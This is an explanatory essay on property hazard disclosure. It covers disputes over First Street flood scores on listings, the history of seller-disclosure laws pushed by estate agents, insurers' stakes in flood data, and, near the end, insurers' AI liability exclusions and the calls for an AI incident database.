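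Jesse Keenan, a climate-risk expert at Tulane University, did not think the agents were trying to hide climate risk. He said that scientists have a limited ability to assess the risk to individual properties, and warned that highly uncertain private scores could make people trust climate science less.

The dispute soon spread beyond Zillow. CRMLS asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to remove the probabilities and flood layers from its listings. Those sites were still showing First Street data in early December 2025, and Redfin said sellers could ask it to remove information they thought was wrong. According to *Calif. Expert Is Working to Restore Climate Risk Scores Deleted by Zillow* (Barber, 2026), Neil Matouka, a California climate policy expert, was developing a browser plugin in January 2026 to put climate data back on Zillow's California listings. In April, the Office of Rep. Casten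 (2026) released a congressional letter expressing alarm at the pressure on companies that publish such information.

Two states then sued First Street, Nebraska in August 2026 and Florida on October 23. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the data inaccurate and the scores "alarmist", but the states still have to prove their allegations. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, had concerns about First Street's marketing but warned that such lawsuits could discourage companies from providing climate-risk data at all. Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026) also reports that the financial firm MSCI recently bought First Street.

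### How far to trust a number for one house

Carter's examples are a serious problem for the model if the facts are right. A house with a 50% chance of flooding each year has about a one in a trillion chance (0.5^40) of staying dry for 40 years. Risk can rise over time, but hardly from near zero to 50%. Either the estimates were badly wrong or they counted shallow water that residents wouldn't call a flood. But Carter did not name the neighbourhoods, and CRMLS presumably picked out its most suspicious examples, so the examples do not show how accurate a typical score is.

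The same argument fails for ordinary flood risk. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 67% chance (0.99^40) of staying dry for 40 years. Most owners at the edge of FEMA's zone could therefore truthfully say they had not seen a flood in decades, even if the map is right.

Other evidence suggests that the figures for single houses are unreliable. In 2024 Bloomberg News compared First Street's 2020 flood estimates for Los Angeles with an academic team's, and the results overlapped only a quarter of the time. At least one of the models must have been wrong about many properties, though the comparison can't show which. USC Dornsife reports that Eby has pointed to the accuracy of First Street's data in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, but this doesn't show that its flood estimates are accurate.

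Showing the 1-to-10 score without the probability, as CRMLS prefers, would make mistakes in the estimate harder to spot without making it more accurate. Carter could check a 50% chance against 40 years without a flood, but it is much less clear what would prove a score of 9 wrong.

The industry also complains mostly about risk estimates that seem too high, but the official map often understates risk. In Houston, nearly three quarters of the homes that Harvey damaged were outside the 100-year zone, and over half were outside the 500-year zone. Half of the buildings that Hurricane Sandy flooded in New York City in 2012 were outside FEMA's mapped zones.

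The map can still be useful despite those figures. Suppose a storm damages 5,000 of the 10,000 homes inside a city's flood zone and 15,000 of the 150,000 outside it. Three quarters of the damaged homes are outside the zone, but a home inside it was five times as likely to be damaged (50% versus 10%). An unusually bad storm will also flood land outside the zone, even if the map is perfect.

The Harvey and Sandy figures are a good reason to improve the maps, and not to assume that homes outside the flood zone are safe. A rule that made sellers disclose only the zone would have reassured most of the Houston buyers whose homes later flooded. Zillow's listings now have a similar weakness, because they show FEMA's zone directly but leave buyers to click through to a model that may give a different estimate of the risk.

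These are weak arguments against disclosing past floods. A seller whose cellar has flooded twice can report that without a model, and most of what FEMA would require sellers to disclose is of this kind. The accuracy objection is strongest against a precise probability for a single address.

### Correcting a bad score

Many owners challenge FEMA's map with a survey, but First Street gives them much less opportunity to dispute its scores. Its policy is generally not to change scores in response to individual requests, and it tells people who dispute a score not to expect a personal reply. The Nebraska Attorney General's *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc* (2026) quotes that policy and alleges that the company keeps some of the underlying data secret or behind a paywall. Eby says the full methods are public. Both could be true, because the company could publish its methods without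 showing an owner the data it used for a particular house.

A couple in Chappaqua, New York, sued Zillow for $500,000 after their home got a flood score of 9 out of 10. They said the rating ignored a dammed stream and the town's stormwater system, and the house was outside FEMA's flood zone. In Virginia, a seller complained that neighbouring houses in the same FEMA zone had much better ratings, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings*. The Virginia complaint is weaker, because houses in one FEMA zone can face very different risks. But an owner is well placed to know if a model has left out a dam, and a policy of ignoring owners' objections is hard to defend.

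Like flood-map corrections, Redfin's solution is likely to lower the disclosed risk and rarely raise it, because mostly sellers with high scores will ask for removal. It would be better to let owners correct the facts about their houses, then rerun the model and keep the new score whether it is higher or lower.

Nebraska also complains that First Street's predictions are well above what past insurance claims suggest. But uninsured floods produce no claims, so even an accurate model would look too pessimistic unless someone adjusts for the missing policies. Nebraska says it does not expect perfect accuracy. It objects that First Street failed to disclose its models' limits, so on that point the state is asking for more disclosure.

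### Who pays when the map changes

The fairness objection is strongest in a place like the south side of Syracuse, a largely African American area with some of the most concentrated poverty in the country. Flood maps from the 1980s showed no risk there from Onondaga Creek. Later measurements showed the creek's flow to be about 25% higher than in earlier studies, and FEMA's preliminary map of 2008 put a large area in the flood zone.

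The city hired engineers twice, got its members of Congress to intervene, and arranged for more dredging of the creek. By the time it adopted the map in August 2016, these efforts had cut the flood zone on the south side by about a third. Many residents were unaware of this. Rich Puchalski, who ran the community group Syracuse United Neighbors, said nobody had involved them in the years of negotiation or told them where to buy insurance and how much it would cost.

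Residents began protesting that autumn. At a community meeting, one activist called the new zones "the new form of redlining", referring to lenders' practice of refusing mortgages in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Others feared that people would abandon their homes. Weill found more removals in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods nationally, but that doesn't help someone in Syracuse with a new insurance bill. A $1,000 policy takes 4% of a $25,000 income but 0.5% of a $200,000 one.

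The residents had a weaker argument when they said the area wasn't at risk because it had not flooded for generations. The last major flood was in 1974, and going that long without one is likely even at the edge of the 100-year zone.

Hiding a flood risk shifts the loss from the current owner to the next buyer. Suppose a house would sell for $100,000 if buyers thought it was safe and $90,000 if they knew about the risk. With disclosure, the current owner loses $10,000, even if they paid full price in good faith, relying on an old official map. Without disclosure, an equally innocent buyer overpays by $10,000. Disclosure can reduce the total loss if it leads the buyer to insure the house or move the boiler upstairs. But if the warning is wrong, the owner loses $10,000 for no reason, so owners have a fair claim to accurate figures and a way to correct errors.

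Most of the immediate cost in Syracuse came from the requirement to buy insurance, which a seller's disclosure form doesn't impose. The government could help with premiums, pay for flood-proofing or buy out owners who want to leave, without removing any houses from the map. It has particular reason to help people whose homes its own map showed as safe for decades.

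## Why estate agents campaigned for seller disclosure

Estate agents began lobbying for disclosure laws in 1985, a year after a California court held one of them liable for a defect that the sellers had concealed. That timing is the main evidence for the view that an industry backs disclosure once silence costs it money, and then writes the terms. Lefcoe, a professor of real estate law, traced the campaign in 2004 and judged it mostly good for buyers. He relied heavily on lawyers for agents' associations and for the brokerage Coldwell Banker, one of whom helped edit the article, so his account is better evidence of agents' motives than of the effect on buyers.

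Agents had good reasons to oppose disclosure. They earn a commission only if the house sells, and disclosing a defect can stop the sale. A candid seller can lose a buyer to a less candid one. Some sellers also tell their agent about a defect in confidence and feel betrayed if the agent passes it on.

### How silence became expensive

In the 1950s a home seller who knew about termites could legally say nothing, but could not actively hide them, for instance by covering a hole with a mattress. Massachusetts's highest court had ruled for a silent seller in 1942, though it acknowledged that the buyer's case had some moral appeal. From the 1960s onward, courts in most states required sellers to disclose known defects that mattered to a buyer and that the buyer would not readily notice. By 2004 Lefcoe found only four states without this duty (Alabama, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah).

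The duty was vague, which made lawsuits expensive. Judges could rarely decide without a trial whether a seller had known about a crack, or whether the buyer should have spotted it. Buyers sued agents as well as sellers. Insurers estimated in the early 1990s that two thirds of these claims involved nondisclosure, and that the average award had more than doubled since 1984.

*Easton v. Strassburger*, decided in 1984, prompted the California lobbying. The Strassburgers had built a house on badly compacted fill, and major landslides damaged the slope in 1973 and 1975. When they sold the house to Mrs. Easton for $170,000, they answered no to a question about past soil problems on the agents' information sheet. One agent had noticed an uneven floor in the guest house, and at least one knew that the house stood on fill. Neither suggested a soil test. Within two years another landslide had undermined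 the driveway and threatened the house. The damaged property may have been worth as little as $20,000.

The jury put 65% of the fault on the sellers, 25% on the builder and 5% on each of the two agents. But under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, whatever their share. The sellers and the builder could not pay, so the sellers' agent had to pay the entire judgment, and later recovered about half from the other agent.

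The court also widened agents' duties, requiring them to inspect the house and tell buyers what reasonable diligence would have revealed, even if they had not noticed it. It reasoned that a rule covering only known defects would protect agents who failed to look.

The court supported its ruling by quoting the code of ethics of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), which described an obligation to discover problems that a competent investigation would reveal. This voluntary standard helped to create a legal duty. NAR responded soon afterwards by deleting the language and telling members that they did not have to discover hidden defects.

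### From one state to two thirds of them

The Strassburgers had given a false answer on a form, and their agent still had to pay. A form alone was therefore not enough to protect agents, who also needed a law that defined who was responsible for the answers.

In a guide published by March 1985, the California Association of Realtors told agents to question the seller, inspect the house, give the buyer the results in writing, discuss them and recommend what to do next. A statute with almost the same requirements took effect in January 1986. Agents still had to inspect houses, but the law judged their care by the knowledge needed to get a licence, and it gave buyers two years to sue for a breach. The association also lobbied to put the seller's disclosure form into the statute to make it harder to change.

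NAR took the campaign national in June 1991, when it adopted a policy of encouraging its state associations to support laws requiring sellers to disclose. Only California and Maine had such laws at the time. By 2004 about two thirds of the states did, and because they had adopted the laws at different times, economists could later test whether the forms reduced flood damage. In Minnesota, where agents' associations pushed for the law, an executive said that agents had been paying millions to settle suits over problems that sellers never told them about.

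Agents could often spread the disclosure form without a statute by writing it into their standard contracts. Lefcoe reports that virtually all sellers in Colorado filled one in, although no disclosure statute required it. But under a voluntary system, a careful agent can lose a listing to a rival who tells the seller to skip the form. A law removes the rival's advantage, so careful firms have a reason to want one even if they already disclose.

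Some of the opposition came from groups that spoke for sellers. In Ohio, the state bar association and the American Association of Retired Persons blocked a proposal to write the form into the statute. An agency drafted the form instead, and the two groups persuaded it to cut the number of topics. This fits the liability explanation, because the forms gave sellers more ways to become liable.

Weinberger (1996), in *Let the Buyer Be Well Informed?*, took a harsher view than Lefcoe. He argued that agents were protecting themselves by shifting the burden of disclosure to their own clients, and that the new statutes had stopped the erosion of *caveat emptor*. Lefcoe points out, however, that most of the statutes left the courts' disclosure rules in place, so sellers still had to reveal serious defects that the form omitted. Weinberger's argument is stronger on the agents' own duties. After *Easton*,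 only five or possibly six states required agents to inspect for the buyer's benefit, while seven firmly limited agents' duties to what they actually knew.

Agents also had commercial reasons to like the forms. Buyers who knew about a defect from the start were less likely to walk away when an inspector found it, and satisfied buyers recommended their agent to friends. But these benefits had existed before 1984 too, and agents had not campaigned for disclosure laws then, so the change in liability explains the timing better.

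### Whether the forms reduced claims

Leonard Zumpano and Ken Johnson tested the agents' hope that disclosure laws would reduce claims against them in a 2003 study of insurance claims against agents in five southern states. About 76% of the suits involved the property's condition. Relative to the number of agents and home sales, claims were far more frequent in Alabama, which still followed *caveat emptor*, than in Louisiana, which required disclosure. Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee also required disclosure and had rates in between.

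The result is consistent with the theory that disclosure protects agents, but the comparison is weak. Only one of the five states, Alabama, lacked a disclosure law, so anything else unusual about it could explain its claims. Louisiana is also a poor contrast. Home sellers there give an implied warranty by law that the house is fit for use, so a buyer may have a good case against the seller and less need to sue an agent.

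In an Ohio study, the share of buyers who were disappointed after closing fell from 15% in a 1990 survey to 5% in a 1996 survey, after the state passed its disclosure law in 1993. The two surveys questioned different buyers in different housing markets, though. Fewer disappointed buyers also may not mean fewer lawsuits, because a signed form gives the buyer's lawyer written proof of what the seller left out. Gary Moore, one of the researchers whose work NAR had cited in its campaign, told Lefcoe in 2003 that he now wondered whether the forms had increased litigation.

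Mike Hull, Coldwell Banker's general counsel in southern California, reported a sizable fall in claims per sale. Yet 90% to 95% of the remaining claims alleged a failure to disclose. If that share was already about nine in ten before the forms were introduced, they could have halved the total without changing it. The evidence that forms reduce claims is suggestive at best, but agents only had to expect a reduction to have a motive for lobbying.

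### What agents gained in the wording

Many of the laws protect agents directly. Under Rhode Island's law, the agent "is not liable for the accuracy or thoroughness" of the seller's written answers, or for defects that the seller did not reveal to the agent. Some states excuse an agent who passes on false information even if the agent was careless. New York's agents must tell sellers and buyers about their rights and obligations under the disclosure law, but have no further duties under it.

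Sellers got some protection too, mainly through the actual-knowledge standard. Utah's agents, for example, rewrote a form that had asked whether each appliance worked. The new version asked whether the seller knew of any problem with it, so that a seller who didn't know the dishwasher was broken would not have promised that it worked.

The forms also typically state that they are not a warranty. A seller who warrants that a house is watertight has to pay if it leaks, even if they didn't know about the problem, whereas under a disclosure rule the seller pays only for concealing a leak or its cause. Lefcoe describes a North Carolina log house that rotted because the builder had laid the logs upside down. The buyers could not prove that the seller knew the true cause of the water damage, and she paid nothing.

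It makes sense to put the first duty on the seller, who has lived in the house and knows most about it. But under a clause like Rhode Island's, which excuses the agent, Mrs. Easton could have been left with a false form, sellers who had no money and an agent who owed her nothing. Agents reply that they are not engineers, and their licensing exams do not test them on construction. A lawyer for the California association opposed giving agents more training in it, because an agent who acted like a home inspector would have to meet an inspector's standard of care.

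The forms refer buyers to professional inspectors instead. After California's law passed, the share of buyers who hired one rose from 20% to 60%. An inspector should find more than an agent would, although the buyer usually has to pay. Inspections are also less useful for detecting past floods than faulty wiring, because a repaired and repainted cellar may show no sign that it flooded.

The industry sometimes wanted more than the weakest form. Oregon's law once let sellers disclaim instead of disclosing, and lawyers tended to recommend disclaiming. But some buyers took a disclaimer as a sign of a bad house or a dishonest seller, so Oregon's agents persuaded the legislature to abolish the option. Elsewhere, some agents told sellers that they could safely tick "unknown" for every question. This was bad advice, because falsely denying knowledge is a misrepresentation. A few forms dropped the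 "unknown" box.

Homebuilders in New Jersey got more generous terms. In 1995 the state's supreme court held builders liable for failing to tell buyers about a toxic landfill half a mile away. The legislature responded by making towns keep public information on such sites. A builder now has to give buyers only the address and phone number of the municipal clerk, and buyers then have five days to look up the information themselves and cancel. AI developers have also supported some of the laws that bind them, and how those laws assign liability matters just as much.

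### California's hazard reports

California's 1998 Natural Hazard Disclosure Law requires sellers and their agents to tell buyers whether a property is in any of six official zones: FEMA's Special Flood Hazard Area, an area that a dam failure would flood, two kinds of earthquake zone and two kinds of fire zone. The duty applies if they know whether the property is in a zone, and also if they don't know but a local agency makes the relevant maps available.

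The law, which combined the six requirements and made agents responsible for compliance, raised the share of sales that included a hazard disclosure from about 10% to at least 90%. These estimates come from a lawyer at Property I.D., which prepared about half of the reports and so had both knowledge of the market and a financial stake in it.

Sellers had trouble finding the maps, so most paid a specialist firm $50 to $100 for a report. Lefcoe estimated the statewide cost from nearly 600,000 resales a year. At 90% compliance, that is about 540,000 reports, or $27 million to $54 million a year.

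Between 20 and 30 firms entered the business after the law passed, and the quality of their reports varied. Some used old maps, or maps drawn at the wrong scale for a single plot. Others marked each property as a dot, which can put a house on the wrong side of a flood boundary that crosses the plot. The law protects sellers and agents from liability for errors in a report they buy, and the firm is responsible only for the items its statement covers. A seller therefore has little reason to pay $100 for a careful report when a $50 one gives the same legal protection. The buyer, who would be hurt by a mistake, usually doesn't choose the firm.

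A report can also be no better than the official map. More than half of the cities that the state considered to have high fire-risk areas got themselves taken off its fire map. The Oakland Hills were removed even though the mapping was prompted by a 1991 fire there that did $1.9 billion of damage. Most agents in the area mention the fire or the fire risk anyway. They have reason to, because a court might decide that the danger was important enough to disclose even if the statute didn't require it.

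Other states tried to deliver the information more cheaply. Hawaii required sellers to disclose similar hazards only after their county had published the maps. By 2003 no county had done so, and sellers ignored the law. New York has a better method for eroding coasts. The state maps the critical areas, writes to each affected owner and hears objections before the map becomes final. An owner who has received the letter must tell any buyer. This keeps the actual-knowledge standard but ensures that the owner knows of the hazard, and nobody has to buy a report.

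### New York's $500 alternative

New York chose a much weaker rule for ordinary house sales. Its 2002 disclosure law required sellers to complete a form, but a seller who failed to do so owed the buyer a $500 credit at closing. A New York City court soon read this as letting sellers opt out completely for $500. Lefcoe, however, thought the statute could also make sellers who deliberately withheld the form liable for the buyer's actual losses.

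In and around New York City, sellers routinely paid the $500 instead of filling in the disclosure form. Upstate, where houses cost less, sellers commonly filled it in, according to *The Amended Property Condition Disclosure Act Update* (Dolgetta, 2024). House prices explain the difference, since $500 is only about 0.06% of the price of an $800,000 house. If a seller thought that completing the form added even a 1% chance of a $60,000 claim, the expected cost of disclosing was $600, so paying the $500 was cheaper.

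The custom also let sellers say nothing without embarrassment. When almost every seller completes a form, buyers may wonder what the exception is hiding, as buyers in Oregon did. Under this custom almost everyone paid $500, so a buyer could not tell an owner with a flooded cellar from one following a lawyer's standard advice.

New York abolished the credit on March 20, 2024, and sellers now must deliver the form before the buyer signs a binding contract. They still answer from actual knowledge and may write "unknown". Dolgetta warns them that an inspection report from when they bought the property may count as knowledge, even if they have forgotten what it said.

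Within three months, some sellers' lawyers were advising clients not to deliver the form. Others were adding contract clauses that asked buyers to waive their rights under the law, accept lower damages or sue within a shorter period. In a competitive market, a buyer may accept such terms rather than lose the house. The repeal ended sellers' legal option to pay a set amount instead of disclosing, but those with enough bargaining power can still try to negotiate a way to avoid disclosure.

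### Florida's narrower form

Florida's courts had required sellers to reveal hidden defects since *Johnson v. Davis* in 1985, but they disagreed about floods. One court ruled for the seller of a house in the East Everglades that flooded badly every rainy season, reasoning that the flooding was common knowledge locally. Another sided with buyers who did not know that their house was in an area where federal flood insurance was unavailable.

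The legislature took up a statutory form in 2024. The original proposal, the Florida Senate's *SB 484* (2024), would have made sellers disclose known flood damage, the number of floods, the flood zone, any insurance or claims, and federal aid. A February draft, the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill No. HB 1049 (2024) Amendment No. 1* (2024), dropped the flood zone and the number of floods but kept questions about known damage and current insurance. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Flood Disclosure in the Sale of Real Property* (2024), the final form dropped those two questions as well and asked only whether the seller had filed a flood insurance claim or received federal aid for flood damage.

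Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. Frank (2024), in *Florida lawmakers force home sellers to disclose floods*, described the result as an ambitious plan that lawmakers had weakened. The drafts do not show who wanted the cuts, so they are not evidence that estate agents wanted them.

The agents' trade association, Florida Realtors, supported the law. Its legislative counsel, Trey Goldman, said it would help buyers decide and reduce disputes after closing, as Inside Climate News reported in *New Law to Provide Florida Homebuyers With More Transparency on Flood History*. The association gave the same two reasons when it listed the form among its achievements in *2024 Legislative Victories* (2024). The narrow questions suited the aim of reducing disputes, because an insurance claim leaves a record and so gives people little to argue about, while a question about "known damage" can lead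 to a dispute over what the seller knew.

But the narrow form also required a seller who had claimed $3,000 for a wet carpet to disclose it, while exempting a neighbour who had paid $25,000 in cash to replace a ruined ground floor. The form was hardest on people who had sensibly bought insurance, and it gave owners who planned to sell a small reason not to make a claim.

Florida closed most of that gap in 2025, again with no votes against. Since October 1, 2025, sellers must also say whether they know of any flooding that damaged the property while they owned it, and disclose repair aid from any source, according to the Florida Senate's *Disclosure of flood risks to prospective purchaser* (2025). The law firm Shutts & Bowen's *Florida's Expanded Flood Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes the current rule as the same three questions.

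The 2025 law created a similar form for landlords who offer leases of a year or more. If the landlord does not provide the form and a flood causes the tenant substantial loss, the tenant can end the lease and recover rent paid in advance. The section for home sellers contains no remedy, so a buyer has to rely on the general law.

It also matters to agents who fills in the form. In Florida Realtors' *Florida Expands Flood Disclosures* (2025), the association's lawyer Richard Swank tells agents that they can point clients in the right direction, but that the disclosure should always be the client's responsibility. The association has sought to limit legal risk in other areas too. According to its *2026 Legislative Final Report* (2026), it got lawmakers to remove a septic-tank disclosure that it called confusing and likely to cause litigation. It also celebrated a new rule on property-tax estimates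 for buyers that protects agents from liability if the figures are wrong.

### A house that flooded twice

Suppose floodwater covered the ground floor of a house in 2018 and again in 2022. The owner had no flood insurance, asked for no aid and paid for the repairs in cash. The owner now wants to sell, and the house shows no sign of damage.

| Form | What the seller must write | What the buyer learns from it |
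|---|---|---|
| Florida, October 2024 to September 2025 | "Has not" filed a claim; "has not" received federal aid | Nothing about either flood |
| Florida, since October 2025 | "Has" knowledge of damaging flooding; "has not" for claims and aid | The house has flooded at least once |
| Texas | "Y" for earlier water penetration from a natural flood | The house has flooded at least once |
| South Carolina | Actual knowledge of the flooding, or "no representation" | Depends on which answer the seller chooses |

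Under Florida's first form, the seller could answer both questions truthfully and still leave the buyer thinking the house had never flooded, although *Johnson v. Davis* might have required the seller to mention the floods. The current form requires the seller to disclose the flooding but not how many times it happened, so the answer is the same for two floods in four years as for a single freak storm. Under the original Senate bill, the buyer would have learned that there had been two floods.

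On the Texas form, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Prop. Code Section 5.008*, sellers are asked whether they are aware of previous water penetration into a structure "due to a natural flood event". The answer doesn't depend on how the owner paid for the repairs. Separate lines cover water released from a reservoir and whether the house is in the 100-year or 500-year zone. If water reached only the garden, the seller could truthfully answer no to the question about natural floods, because it concerns structures.

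South Carolina revised its form in June 2023 to give buyers more flood history. For each item, the owner can report actual knowledge or choose "no representation", according to Open Exam Prep's *South Carolina Property Condition Disclosure* (2026), a study guide for estate agents. The second choice would keep both floods off the form, but the statute preserves the buyer's other legal remedies, and an agent who knows about the floods must disclose them whatever the owner writes. The sale is still valid if the owner never delivers the form, according to Justia's *Delivery of and effect of failure to provide disclosure statement* (2023).

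The Florida and Texas forms differ more if the house has changed hands since the floods. Suppose the owner ticked "has" when selling it in November 2025, and the new owner, who knows about the flooding, resells it two years later. In Texas the answer is still yes, because the question has no time limit. Florida's question covers only flooding during the seller's own ownership, so the new owner can truthfully tick "has no".

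## What insurers gain and lose when hazard information is public

A seller who hides a house's past flooding gets a higher price, while the company that insures the house against floods takes on a risk it hasn't charged for. So insurers that pay flood claims want accurate hazard data, though sellers and developers often do not. But insurers have less reason to want the data published, because they can profit from knowing more than their rivals.

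Suppose 100 houses look alike on the public map, but ten of them cost an insurer $3,000 a year each on average and the other 90 cost $200. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $480 to break even, ignoring its running costs. A rival with a better model can offer the owners of the 90 safer houses a policy at $300 and make $100 on each, leaving the first insurer with ten policies that lose $2,520 apiece. If the better model became public, other insurers could make the same offer, and competition would take away most of the profit. The rival therefore wants to keep its estimates secret, even though it wants owners to tell it everything.

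### Why private insurers gave up on floods

Private companies sold flood insurance from 1895 until the Mississippi flood of 1927, and left the market after further losses in 1928, according to Knowles and Kunreuther's *Troubled Waters* (2014). Major floods had often bankrupted these insurers, as the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* notes. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016), insurers withdrew mainly because flood costs were hard to predict, one flood could hit a whole region at once, and the buyers were mostly the people at greatest risk, which pushed premiums up. The industry concluded that flood insurance "cannot successfully be written".

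Better data would have solved only part of this problem. Eric Smith, who ran the reinsurer Swiss Re in the Americas, blamed "a lack of data" in WAMC's *Why Is the Government in the Flood Insurance Business* (2013), because an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. But even an insurer with perfect estimates has trouble if many losses happen at once. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and rarely more than 130. If the houses are all in one valley and flood together, the average is still 100 a year, but the insurer gets no claims in most years and 10,000 in a flood year.

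Insurers therefore wanted somebody else to carry the worst losses. In 1951, President Truman proposed private flood insurance backed by the government, but Congress didn't pass it. Congress created a programme in 1956 that never operated, largely because the insurance industry did not support it, according to the National Academies. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the industry was more willing to support one. Scripps News' *Federal Flood Insurance Exists Because Private Insurers Wanted Out* reports that private insurers lobbied Congress for three years to set up federal flood insurance. Their terms included subsidies, an industry pool and a federal fund to help pay losses in the early years.

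Under the original National Flood Insurance Program, 89 companies pledged $42 million to a pool that shared flood risk with the government. The National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015) gives an example of how the risk was to be divided. If accurate premiums for all the policies came to $100 million but owners paid only $40 million, the companies would carry 40% of the risk and the government 60%. The Treasury would also cover catastrophic losses. A Senate committee expected the companies' share to grow as new buildings, whose owners paid the full price, replaced subsidised old ones.

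### Selling a policy without bearing the loss

If that had happened, the industry would have had more money at stake in accurate maps every year. Instead, within a decade the government took over both the risk and rate-setting. Insurers returned as sellers in the 1980s under the Write Your Own arrangement. A company sells the federal policy under its own name, handles the claims and receives an expense allowance, but bears none of the flood loss and doesn't set the price.

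Claims from the 2005 storms, including Hurricane Katrina, exceeded the total the NFIP had paid in its history until then. By the end of 2013 the programme owed the Treasury $24 billion, and the companies whose names were on the policies owed none of it.

This changes what an insurer gains from good hazard information. If the map misses a house that later floods, a company that bears the risk may have to pay for the mistake, while a Write Your Own company has at most lost a sale. It benefits when more people buy policies, so it has a reason to like warnings to home buyers, and even a flood zone that is too large. It has much less reason to pay engineers to find out whether the warnings are right. (Companies that sell their own private flood policies still bear the loss.)

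### Whose information insurers want published

Stuart News' *Sellers Should Be Required To Reveal Flood Risk For Homes* (2019) said that Florida's insurance industry, "a lobbying powerhouse in Tallahassee", supported requiring sellers to disclose flood risk, while estate agents and development interests resisted it. But the newspaper also urged the industry's lobbyists to push for a law, which suggests that they weren't pushing very hard. Florida did not pass one until 2024.

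This is only an opinion piece, but insurers would have good reason to agree. A seller's form costs them nothing, and a buyer who learns of a past flood is more likely to want a policy. Guy McClurkan, of the Federal Association for Insurance Reform, argued similarly in the article that families without proper disclosure can underinsure their homes or not insure them at all.

Insurers have been less enthusiastic about publishing their own figures. In October 2022 the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office proposed collecting home insurance data by ZIP code from large insurers, to see where climate risk was making cover expensive or hard to get. Trade associations objected that this would be costly and duplicate the work of state regulators. The states collected data themselves in 2024 and shared some of it with the Treasury, which published an analysis in January 2025.

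The Senate Budget Committee asked insurers how often they declined to renew policies, and it published county figures in December 2024. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association replied that the figures didn't show why insurers had dropped customers, and that collecting such data could harm competition.

The first objection is fair, since an insurer may drop a house because of an old roof or frequent lawsuits in the state, but insurers could publish their reasons too. The objection about competition is stronger against releasing one company's prices or risk model than against releasing county totals that combine many companies. These disputes concerned ordinary home insurance, which normally excludes floods, so they are better evidence of how insurers feel about publishing their own data than of how they feel about flood maps.

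### Who can see a house's past claims

The most useful flood record for a buyer is often the list of past claims on the house. FEMA holds that list for federal policies, but it treats the claims on a particular address as a record about an individual, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the release of such records. A buyer therefore has to get the list through the owner, and will have to unless Congress passes a law like the Flood History Information Act.

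FEMA publishes past flood insurance claims with the addresses removed and the locations blurred. Researchers can use this data to estimate how often an area floods and how much the damage costs, but a home buyer can't tell which houses on the street had claims.

Home insurers also share claims through a private database called CLUE, run by the data company LexisNexis. A seller can order a report covering up to seven years of claims on the house and give it to the buyer. But because ordinary home insurance excludes floods, a house that has flooded three times can have a clean CLUE report. A buyer who doesn't know this might take the report as evidence that the house hasn't flooded.

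The privacy rule has a legitimate purpose, because a claims history can reveal what happened to a family and how much money it received. But the case for secrecy is weaker when the owner is selling, because the risk stays with the house after the family leaves, and FEMA could release the date and size of a claim without naming the claimant.

### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers face some of the same problems with AI as with floods. Most business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that insurers did not price into premiums, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little loss history to work from and that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims. Businesses that use the same model could all suffer losses at once, like houses in the same valley during a flood.

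In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another applies only to harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a business's products and completed work.

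Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from coverage. The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed for exclusions in 2026.

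Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware). The research organisation RAND read the filings and found no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the largest group of insurers still neither covers nor excludes AI explicitly. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

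W.R. Berkley filed the exclusion that matters most for disclosure. It would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI and over a company's statements about its AI. If investors sued executives for exaggerating what their AI could do, or for inadequately disclosing their use of it, the policy would not pay. An insurer that had to pay for misleading statements would have a reason to check what a company says before selling it a policy. This exclusion removes that reason, although executives without cover might be more careful.

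Other insurers are selling AI cover. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it. Among specialist firms, Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Some British insurers have started to state expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect this market to grow as cyber insurance did and think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted.

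### Would insurers make AI developers disclose more?

Insurers want more information about both AI capabilities and AI incidents. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most advanced models because releases were restricted and public tests had become too easy. Insurers also lack data on incidents. In July, people from AIUC, Aon, QBE and Generali joined researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND to recommend a voluntary, anonymous incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

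Existing public records of AI incidents and lawsuits are a poor basis for setting premiums. In one database that RAND examined, 84% of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. In another, 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Insurers can therefore learn little from a count of incidents about which ones will lead to an expensive claim, just as they can't work out repair costs from a count of floods.

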